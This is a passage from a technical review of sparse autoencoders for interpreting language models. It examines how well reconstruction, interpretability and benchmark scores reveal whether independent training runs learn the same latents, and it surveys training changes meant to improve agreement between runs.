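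In a space of 100 dimensions, good reconstruction may be possible even with directions unrelated to the true ones. Among 3,200 random directions, the best match for a given vector will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. If 20 such steps worked equally well, only about 8% would remain, for an explained variance above 0.9. This estimate is optimistic, because later steps would probably remove less than the first and an ordinary encoder can't search in this way. Still, it suggests that even a score well above 0.71 would not have been strong evidence of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on real activations, dictionaries forced to stay near random starting directions reconstructed almost as well as fully trained ones.

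The same calculation is a reason not to apply the 7% to 9% figure to language models. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 concepts per dimension because real dictionaries often have about 32 latents per dimension. But the overlap between random directions depends far more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. In their data, a typical concept has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.35. The corresponding figure in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data is about 0.15, and they estimate that a billion concepts would produce the same overlap in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If that is right, concepts overlap much more in the 100-dimensional experiment than in a real model.

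BatchTopK can do well when concepts are less crowded. On Tang and colleagues' benchmark, which has 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, it matched TopK and recovered about 85% of the concepts with a similarity above 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none by that standard, and their average best similarities were only 0.21 and 0.24. Their transcoder recovered 23.6%, although its average best similarity was a fairly high 0.84. Tang and colleagues don't report how well any of these dictionaries reconstructed, so we can't tell whether the ones that failed also had low explained variance.

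### Correlated concepts

Korznikov and colleagues made their 3,200 concepts independent of one another, which is unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark to include the complications they expect in a language model. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. About two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies. In such a hierarchy, "golden retriever" could occur only with "dog", and "dog" and "bird" could not occur together. The benchmark also includes weaker correlations among the concepts.

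In their own tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true concepts, because they assume that language models also have more concepts than any dictionary has latents. Since no dictionary can then recover every concept, they measure how closely the latents match true directions and how well each latent's activity predicts whether its closest true concept is present.

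Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents by both measures, despite poor explained variance. Autoencoders that choose their latents by matching pursuit instead of with an ordinary encoder had the best explained variance, but their latents were poor by both measures. Anyone who chose an architecture by reconstruction would therefore not have chosen the one that was best at finding concepts.

Even the Matryoshka latents reached an average F1 score of only about 0.88 at best as detectors of their concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained simple classifiers with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common concepts, and these averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect those concepts more accurately.

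Matching pursuit seems to gain its advantage from accidental overlaps between directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the concepts overlap more, matching pursuit's explained variance rose even though its latents got worse, while the explained variance of the other architectures fell. This resembles the calculation with random directions. In a space with few dimensions, some latent will always point roughly towards the part not yet reconstructed, and matching pursuit, which searches for such a latent at every step, can use it to reduce the error.

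Stronger correlations also raised explained variance for every architecture except Matryoshka, where dead latents probably interfered. But the latents became slightly worse at detecting concepts, probably because one latent can represent two concepts that often occur together, the same mixing as in feature hedging. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between architectures, because the effect was small and similarity to the true directions showed no clear trend.

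The two teams got conflicting results for Matryoshka autoencoders on the same benchmark. These autoencoders had the worst recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' runs and the best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. Training details may explain the difference, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders are prone to dead latents and added a loss term to revive them. Ranking the dictionaries by explained variance gave an almost correct order in one set of runs and a poor one in the other. A researcher who didn't know the true concepts couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

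*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, treats a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient". The Matryoshka results suggest that this requirement is only a minimum standard. A dictionary that fails to reconstruct most of the activations is missing a lot, but of two reasonably good dictionaries, the one with the larger reconstruction error may have the better concepts.

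### The language model's loss

Many papers report a second score, which measures how well the language model still works when it has to use the reconstruction. Researchers replace the activations at one place in the model with the autoencoder's output and measure the loss on next-token prediction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the loss recovered as

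$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where *L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0. If the loss is 2.5 normally, 2.6 with the reconstruction and 10.5 with zeros, the score is 1 − 0.1/8, or about 0.99.

This score improves on explained variance by reflecting how errors affect the model's predictions. A small error in a direction the model uses can change the score more than a large error in a direction it doesn't use. But the later layers receive only the reconstruction, not the latents behind it, so two dictionaries that produce the same reconstruction lead to the same predictions and get the same score.

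Rare concepts hardly affect this score either, for the same reason that removing rarely active latents hardly changed GPT-2's average loss. If missing a concept raises the loss by 1 on one token in 100,000, the loss recovered in the example falls by about one millionth.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how little the score can reveal about a dictionary on a real model. They trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. The loss recovered was slightly lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and generally very close with 25 or 50 million. In one ReLU configuration with 16,384 latents, it was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million.

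The dictionaries were much less alike than the scores. Ghosh and colleagues counted how many latents each one shared with the full version, using the same test as Paulo and Belrose:

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The loss alone gave little reason to train past 50 million tokens, but at that point fewer than three in ten BatchTopK latents closely matched a latent in the dictionary trained on ten times as much data.

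These figures don't show how much of the mismatch more data would remove, because Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare two full versions with each other. The figures may also overstate the agreement. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries, such as latent 2,782 with latent 2,782. With thousands of latents in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, the matching may partly reflect the shared starting point, as with Gemma Scope, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

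## Why do interpretability and monosemanticity scores not reveal the disagreement?

An automated interpretability score measures how well a written description of one latent predicts when that latent fires. The score depends on only one dictionary, so it is the same whether every other training run finds the latent or none does. Most other scores for judging dictionaries have the same limitation. Even dictionaries with partly random weights, and dictionaries trained on untrained language models, sometimes score nearly as high as ordinary ones.

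All the experiments in this section use sparse autoencoders. Researchers could run the same checks on transcoders, but the results might differ.

### How an automated interpretability score works

Korznikov and colleagues use much the same procedure as Paulo and Belrose. GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the latent. Half of them do, and the latent's score is the share of correct predictions. The dictionary's score is the average over 200 randomly chosen latents.

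Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test set of 14 passages per latent, including 12 chosen because they activate the latent. On such a test, a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.86, so a score of 0.85 that looks good in one paper could be poor in another.

The score depends on whether someone can describe a latent, not on which of several possible concepts it stands for. For example, one of the eight-latent dictionaries for coloured shapes combines red with each shape, and another combines green with each shape. Every latent in both has an exact description, though some are awkward, such as "circles that aren't red", so a perfect judge would give both dictionaries a score of 1. Averaging the latents' scores doesn't reveal the difference either, because the average leaves out what the descriptions say.

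In practice, the score is somewhat related to reproducibility, as Paulo and Belrose's results suggested. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among Gerasimov and colleagues' stable latents as among their unstable ones. But a score above 0.7 is only weak evidence that a latent is stable, since their counts imply that roughly 77% of the stable latents and 64% of the unstable ones scored that high.

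Interpretability can also improve while reproducibility gets worse. *SAEBench* compared over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven architectures and found that interpretability scores generally rise with dictionary size, whereas agreement between seeds tends to fall. Sparser codes, however, often have both better interpretability and more agreement.

### Dictionaries with random parts

If a dictionary needed to learn the model's concepts to score well, one with partly random weights should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

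- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change. Training adjusts the decoder directions and the thresholds at which latents fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

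Besides reconstruction and interpretability, the researchers used two tests from *SAEBench*. One of them, sparse probing, checks whether individual latents track concepts that people have labelled, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. For each concept, they find the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a simple classifier on that latent alone. They also run a version of this test with the best five latents.

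RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. The researchers encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They decode the result and put it back into the model. After a perfect edit, the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The final score is the average of how often the intended fact changes (the "cause" score) and how often the others stay the same (the "isolation" score).

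These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

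With JumpReLU, explained variance was 0.85 after full training and 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder, but only 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders on all four measures, but this is true only if one takes the best baseline for each measure. The near-ties on interpretability and RAVEL come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the near-tie on probing (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder. Even the frozen decoder uses some information about Gemma's activations, because its random directions come from a distribution with the same covariance. With directions spread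 evenly over the whole space, explained variance was 0.43 instead of 0.57.

Across the layers and models tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Each version had three seeds, so some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect.

### How low can these scores go?

The difference between the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.66 and the fully trained dictionary's 0.72 is more meaningful than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *SAEBench*, probing the coordinates of Gemma's activations at the same layer, without any dictionary, already scores 0.65. The soft-frozen decoder barely improves on that baseline, while the frozen decoder keeps a little over half of the fully trained dictionary's advantage. The gap between the soft-frozen decoder and full training is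 also clear when probing with five latents, where they score 0.72 and 0.85.

RAVEL also has a high baseline. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of about 0.5. One of the frozen JumpReLU dictionaries for Llama 3 8B had zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy, but it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored close to 0.5, including the fully trained one. The scores in these two settings are close mostly because none of the dictionaries could make the edits.

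The results for layer 12 of Gemma are more informative. Measured as the gain above 0.5, the frozen decoder's RAVEL score is about a quarter of the fully trained dictionary's, the frozen encoder's is about two thirds, and the soft-frozen decoder's is the same. Dictionaries with fully random parts therefore score lower, though the penalty is smaller than one would like, and the soft-frozen decoder isn't penalised at all.

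### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues describe the changes to a soft-frozen decoder as vanishingly small, but a turn of 37 degrees leaves plenty of room for learning. At the limit, a decoder direction is

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{s} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v},$$

where **s** is the random start and **v** is a vector of length 1, at right angles to **s**, that training can choose. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given concept. Training can therefore turn **v** towards the concept and give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it.

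They calculate that the chance of a particular concept's direction lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent, meaning a similarity of at least 0.8, is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still be useful for editing the model. Their experiments with tighter limits are stronger evidence. When latents had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their random start, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, although explained variance fell to 0.69.

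An SAE with a soft-frozen decoder can still get a high interpretability score because the score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still free to learn. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant test of interpretability, and the scores dropped a lot when it was frozen.

The soft-frozen decoder can also be used to test whether these scores detect disagreement between runs, though Korznikov and colleagues didn't use it that way. Suppose two runs start from unrelated random directions **s** and **s′**, and both learn the same concept **c** as far as the limit allows. Their latents are then about 0.8**s** + 0.6**c** and 0.8**s′** + 0.6**c**. Because **s** and **s′** are nearly perpendicular to each other and to **c**, the cosine similarity between the latents is about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Almost no latents would pass the usual threshold of 0.7.

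Two soft-frozen dictionaries with different seeds should therefore disagree almost completely by the usual measure, yet each can score about as well as a fully trained dictionary on interpretability and RAVEL. This is an inference from the geometry, not a measurement. The inference covers only decoder directions, so the two encoders might still respond to much the same text.

Ordinary training does learn something, since it consistently reconstructs better than the restricted versions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new architecture and claiming progress only on measures where it clearly beats them.

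### Autoencoders for untrained models

Another way to check a score is to randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

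As a control, the researchers also gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred. The word "cat" had a different vector each time, so a latent had little to respond to consistently.

They scored with a variant called fuzzing. The judge reads passages in which some tokens are marked and decides whether the marks correctly show where the latent fires. The result is an AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

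In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while the control was near 0.5. In the smallest models, random weights scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that interpretability scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The scores therefore have some use for this purpose, but they worked worst on the model closest in size to those people want to interpret.

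The likely reason is that even a random transformer gives a token similar activations wherever it appears. An autoencoder can then learn a latent that fires on a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activation over different tokens. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and ln 8, or about 2.1, if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random copies, it was mostly lower and didn't rise in the same way. Interpretability scores don't capture this difference because the description "the word 'cat'" can predict one latent's activity as accurately as "sarcastic praise" predicts another's.

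The latents found in a random model may be accurate, since that model does represent which token it is reading. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder might describe such a network faithfully, but their result undermines the inference that a latent with a high interpretability score reflects something the model learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on GPT-2 but also measured reproducibility. When GPT-2 had random weights, the stable fraction fell sharply and most latents were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds, yet the interpretability scores could still be high. This is direct evidence that a dictionary can be easy to describe even when it changes almost entirely from one run to the next.

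One possible reason that latents for single words fail to reappear is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while these dictionaries have only 16,384 latents. Each run must leave out or group some tokens, and there may be little reason to prefer one grouping to another in a random network. Whatever the reason, agreement between seeds identified the untrained model, which the interpretability score could not reliably do in this case. The experiment covers only one model and one type of autoencoder, though, and other random networks might produce latents that are both uninteresting and reproducible.

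### Noise in the benchmark scores

*SAEBench* also includes two tests based on removing latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained to recognise professions on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. Researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier then recognises professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. Researchers set the latents most relevant to one class to zero and measure whether that class's classifier loses more accuracy than the others.

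Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the evaluations on a single Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random choices made during testing. From the spread of the results, he calculated how far apart two scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
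| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

He then trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the variants. Four were reconstruction measures, two came from a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, and the last was RAVEL. On many of the others, including standard one-latent probing, a different variant scored best with each seed.

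The random seed therefore affects the scores, but not in a way that would help a researcher find the disagreement. If probing accuracy changes from 0.72 to 0.70 between two runs, the cause could be noise in the test, a change in a few latents, or a change in thousands. Equal scores don't rule out any of these either.

Chanin also checked some of the tests on artificial data with known concepts. SCR gave 11 of 35 trained dictionaries a higher score than a perfect dictionary that contained the true directions and their exact activations. TPP, at its standard setting, had almost no correlation with how well the dictionaries matched the true directions. On Gemma, both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

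Sparse probing did better, and its scores correlated with recovery of the true directions at about 0.5 to 0.9 on most tasks. But its simplest version saturated early. With 16 latents, accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every dictionary, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This check can't be applied to automated interpretability or RAVEL, because the artificial data contain no text to describe and there is no language model to edit.

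Gerasimov and colleagues compared reproducibility with benchmark scores more directly. They built a GPT-2 dictionary from latents that had reappeared in many runs, trained it briefly, and tested it against a standard one. The new dictionary scored higher on one-latent probing (0.673 versus 0.656) and interpretability (0.850 versus 0.818), but lower on SCR (0.258 versus 0.269) and TPP (0.090 versus 0.107). Only the interpretability difference is larger than the corresponding limit in the table, and those limits are a rough guide here because they come from a different model and partly from different settings. The two dictionaries therefore scored similarly, even though the new one consisted mostly of latents that other runs also find and the standard one had many more that they don't.

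### Latents that account for most of the activation

Averaging interpretability over randomly chosen latents treats them all as equally important. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that latents with a larger share of the activation should count for more. They call this share a latent's dominance:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_j |f_j(\mathbf{x})|}.$$

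If three latents are active on an input, with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of dictionaries with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents. In the median dictionary, the ten latents that fire most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some, more than 30%. A random sample of 200 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would usually include none of its ten most frequently firing latents.

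Their main finding is that the dominant latents, those that contribute most to a dictionary's reconstructions, are systematically less interpretable than the rest. These latents are also more redundant, meaning that other latents in the same dictionary have nearly identical decoder directions. A dictionary can therefore have a high average interpretability score even though its dominant latents are hard to interpret.

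How much weighting by dominance changes the score depends on the dictionary. Suppose the ten most active latents score 0.6 and all the others score 0.9. The plain average is 0.90. Weighting by dominance lowers it to about 0.88 if the ten account for 7.8% of the activation, and to 0.81 if they account for 30%.

Zhang and Wang also found that sparser dictionaries tend to have more dominant latents, in 17 of 18 combinations of size and architecture for GPT-2. They ask whether stronger sparsity separates concepts or mainly concentrates activation in fewer latents. Part of the trend may be arithmetic, because the average share per active latent is 5% when 20 are active and 0.5% when 200 are.

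Dominance weighting wouldn't detect disagreement between runs, because it still describes one dictionary at a time. Zhang and Wang's criteria for a good dictionary have the same limitation. They require it to be complete, monosemantic and sparse, with no redundant or dead latents. For the coloured shapes, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both meet all five criteria, as long as we judge each by its own list of concepts. Zhang and Wang say that one must fix the set of concepts and its level of detail before judging monosemanticity, but the level of detail is what differs between these two dictionaries.

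Redundancy could at least serve as a warning, since Song and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement in their artificial data to surplus latents that fit the same direction. Dominance might also be useful for weighting agreement between runs. Two runs that share only a small fraction of their latents could still be similar in practice if those latents account for most of the activation. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest transcoders, the few shared latents produced far more of the activations than their number would suggest.

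### Texts on which a latent should fire

Interpretability scores can also miss exceptions. Suppose a latent fires on only half of all mentions of watermelons. The test passages are either ones that activate the latent, which all mention watermelons, or random ones, which rarely do. The description "watermelons" therefore predicts almost perfectly which test passages activate the latent, and the score doesn't reflect the mentions on which it fails to fire.

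Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show a language model 15 short passages that activate a latent and ask the model to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The test uses no written description of the latent, so a poor description can't lower the score.

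They applied it to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity and interpretability were only weakly correlated (0.24).

A low score could also mean that the language model wrote bad imitations, so the researchers had people judge a sample without knowing where each text came from. The judges rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The imitations therefore seem good enough to attribute most of the failures to the latents.

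Only 6% of the highly interpretable latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, but Tian and colleagues tested a favourable selection. They excluded rare latents and latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the latents in this dictionary. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, which fits the finding that feature absorption gets worse with dictionary size.

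Sensitivity might detect some of the defects that make runs differ, such as a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short". It wouldn't reliably detect when a run divides concepts differently without such a defect. For example, the two transcoders for French legal text each have a "French" latent, but one of these latents doesn't fire on legal text. Its examples would contain no legal text, and most imitations of them wouldn't either, so both latents would probably pass.

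Researchers could adapt the method slightly to compare runs by generating texts for a latent in one dictionary and checking whether some latent in another dictionary fires on those texts and on little else. This test, which Tian and colleagues didn't try, would measure agreement by what latents respond to, without relying on decoder directions.

### Which claims each score can support

The table relates the eight *SAEBench* tests and the two newer measures to three claims: that latents are interpretable, that independent runs learn the same latents, and that the model uses them. A good result is at most partial evidence for the claim listed, and weaker evidence if dictionaries with random parts score equally well. The last row is for comparison.

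| Score | What it measures | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered at a given L0 | How well the model predicts text when it has to use the reconstruction | Use by the model, but only for the reconstruction as a whole |
| Automated interpretability | How well a description predicts when a latent fires | Interpretability |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents track a labelled concept | Interpretability, for the few concepts tested |
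| Feature absorption | How often first-letter latents fail to fire on cases that other latents cover | Interpretability, if absorption is low |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about an entity and leaves others alone | Use by the model, but weakly, because soft-frozen decoders do as well |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents that fire on biology texts removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects | Use by the model, for the latents suppressed |
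| SCR | Whether removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier | Little, given Chanin's results |
| TPP | Whether removing a class's latents harms mainly that class's classifier | Little, for the same reason |
| Dominance-weighted monosemanticity | How interpretable latents are, with more weight on those with a larger share of the activation | Interpretability, especially of the most active latents |
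| Feature sensitivity | Whether a latent fires on new texts similar to those that activate it | Interpretability, in particular that a latent has few hidden exceptions |
| Agreement between seeds | Whether independent runs learn matching latents | Reproducibility |

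## Can training be changed so that independent runs agree?

Several changes to training make independent runs agree more, but the gains are smaller on language models than on artificial data and image models. Some methods that work almost perfectly on artificial data make agreement worse on language models. All the experiments here use sparse autoencoders.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary autoencoder can point its decoder directions anywhere, including places where the model has no activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, remove much of this freedom by building every direction out of real activations. They group the activations of an image model into 32,000 clusters and take the centre of each. Each decoder direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, with weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. In matrix form, with one direction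 per row,

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where *C* contains the fixed cluster centres, *W* the learned weights, and Λ a small learned deviation whose size a constant δ limits. Without Λ, the directions cannot leave the convex hull of the centres, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The constraint applies only to the decoder, so it works with any encoder. Fel and colleagues mostly used TopK.

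On DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.542 for TopK to 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal version. Explained variance barely changed (0.895 and 0.893). Convex nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds its directions from data points, agreed about equally well (0.933) but explained only 55% of variance.

Some of this gain may come from the starting point. In the pseudocode, each latent starts exactly at a cluster centre. If the runs shared one set of centres, their dictionaries were identical before training, whereas ordinary runs start from unrelated random directions. Training an unconstrained TopK autoencoder from the same centres would show how much the constraint contributes.

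The archetypal directions are also more alike within a single dictionary. If the stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report follow the usual definition, a single axis accounts for about 17% of the directions' total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK. Two unrelated latents could therefore have an average similarity of up to about 0.17, which raises the score a little but is far too small to explain 0.927.

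Some evidence suggests that the constraint improves the latents as well as making them repeatable. One test compared the latents with the directions an image classifier uses to recognise its classes. With 32,000 latents, the average similarity between a class direction and the closest latent rose from 0.17 to 0.56 on the ConvNeXt model and from 0.29 to 0.50 on a vision transformer. However, a classifier's directions probably point roughly towards the average image of each class, so the cluster centres might score well before any training. With only 512 latents, the same constrained version did worse than TopK on ConvNeXt (0.12 against 0.17).

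In another test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a latent that detected it. On DINOv2 the accuracy was 0.81 for TopK and about 0.95 for the archetypal versions. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the size of the set, so TopK was only slightly above the top of that range, while the archetypal versions were well above it.

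It's unclear whether any of this carries over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal autoencoders on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, leave the directions free but make each latent's position in the dictionary matter. Where a Matryoshka autoencoder uses a handful of nested portions of its dictionary, their ordered autoencoder uses every possible portion:

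$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \le \ell} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2,$$

where *p*(ℓ) is the weight given to reconstructing with the first ℓ latents alone.

Suppose the activations fill a plane, with a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and latents can be negative. Any two perpendicular directions reconstruct every point exactly, so the ordinary loss is the same for every such pair. But if the first latent must also minimise the error when used alone, it should lie along the longer axis, which leaves an average squared error of 1 instead of up to 4. This ordering determines the directions here, but it wouldn't for points spread evenly around a circle, because every first direction then leaves the same error.

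Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the ordered loss recovers the true dictionary, with concepts ordered by how often they occur. The proof assumes conditions under which the dictionary is already unique except for its order, and matching latents between runs already removes differences in order.

The theorem also doesn't seem to hold as stated. In one counterexample, three perpendicular concepts occur two at a time, and the first latent points exactly along concept 1. When this latent has to reconstruct alone, tilting it slightly towards concept 2 lowers the total loss, for the same reason that latents mix concepts when L0 is too low. The true dictionary therefore doesn't minimize the loss.

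The results on language models are mixed. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, Wang and colleagues found that ordered autoencoders agreed less across runs overall than Matryoshka ones. They agreed more over the early part of the dictionary, but fell behind one of the two Matryoshka versions somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. On Pythia 70M they lost this advantage at around 128 latents. The ordered autoencoders also reconstructed slightly worse and took more compute to train.

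In some pairs in the Pythia experiment, one run used text from the Pile and the other used Dolma, a separate collection. Agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than in pairs trained on the same collection, which supports the suspicion that the usual seed comparisons overstate how well independent laboratories would agree.

### Changing the encoder

Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to a TopK autoencoder. They first replaced TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the *k* activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. A single latent can then replace a pair with opposite directions, and ordinary dictionaries often contain such pairs.

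They then added a penalty on overlap between latents that are likely to be active together, motivated by their theorem on near-identifiability. For a set *S* of latents, the penalty amounts to

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j \in S} (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)^2.$$

The penalty is zero if the directions are all perpendicular, and 0.36 for two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.6. On each input, it applies to the 2*k* latents with the largest values before the encoder discards any.

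The last change gives the encoder several passes over the same input. Each pass computes

$$\mathbf{z}^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}\big(S\,\mathbf{z}^{(i-1)} + W(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big),$$

where *S* is now a learned matrix that lets active latents raise or lower the others. If one latent already accounts for part of the input, the next pass can reduce a second latent that would have covered the same part. Nelson and colleagues used five passes.

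On artificial data with 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions, this made independent runs agree almost perfectly. The code overlap between runs was 0.113 for TopK, 0.487 for AbsTopK with or without the penalty, and 0.997 with the multistep encoder. When the true directions came in clusters, which makes them harder to tell apart, the full method still had an overlap of 0.873.

AbsTopK has an advantage on the artificial data, though, because the true activations come from a normal distribution and about half of them are negative. An ordinary TopK autoencoder would need two latents for every concept, but it had only one per concept.

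Real activations gave a different result:

| Version | Pythia 160M: error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | DINOv2: error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With penalty and multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

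The multistep encoder has the lowest error on both models but also the lowest agreement between runs, for both dictionaries and codes. AbsTopK alone did best on Pythia, with an overlap of 0.631. Each run has 40 active latents, and at this overlap two runs share about 31 of them, compared with 23 for TopK. On DINOv2, AbsTopK hardly changed the codes.

The penalty partly worked as designed, making the dictionary better at determining its own codes. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder of their trained Pythia dictionaries with matching pursuit, the overlap was 0.472 with the penalty and 0.398 without it. But with the ordinary encoder, adding the penalty lowered the overlap on Pythia from 0.631 to 0.526.

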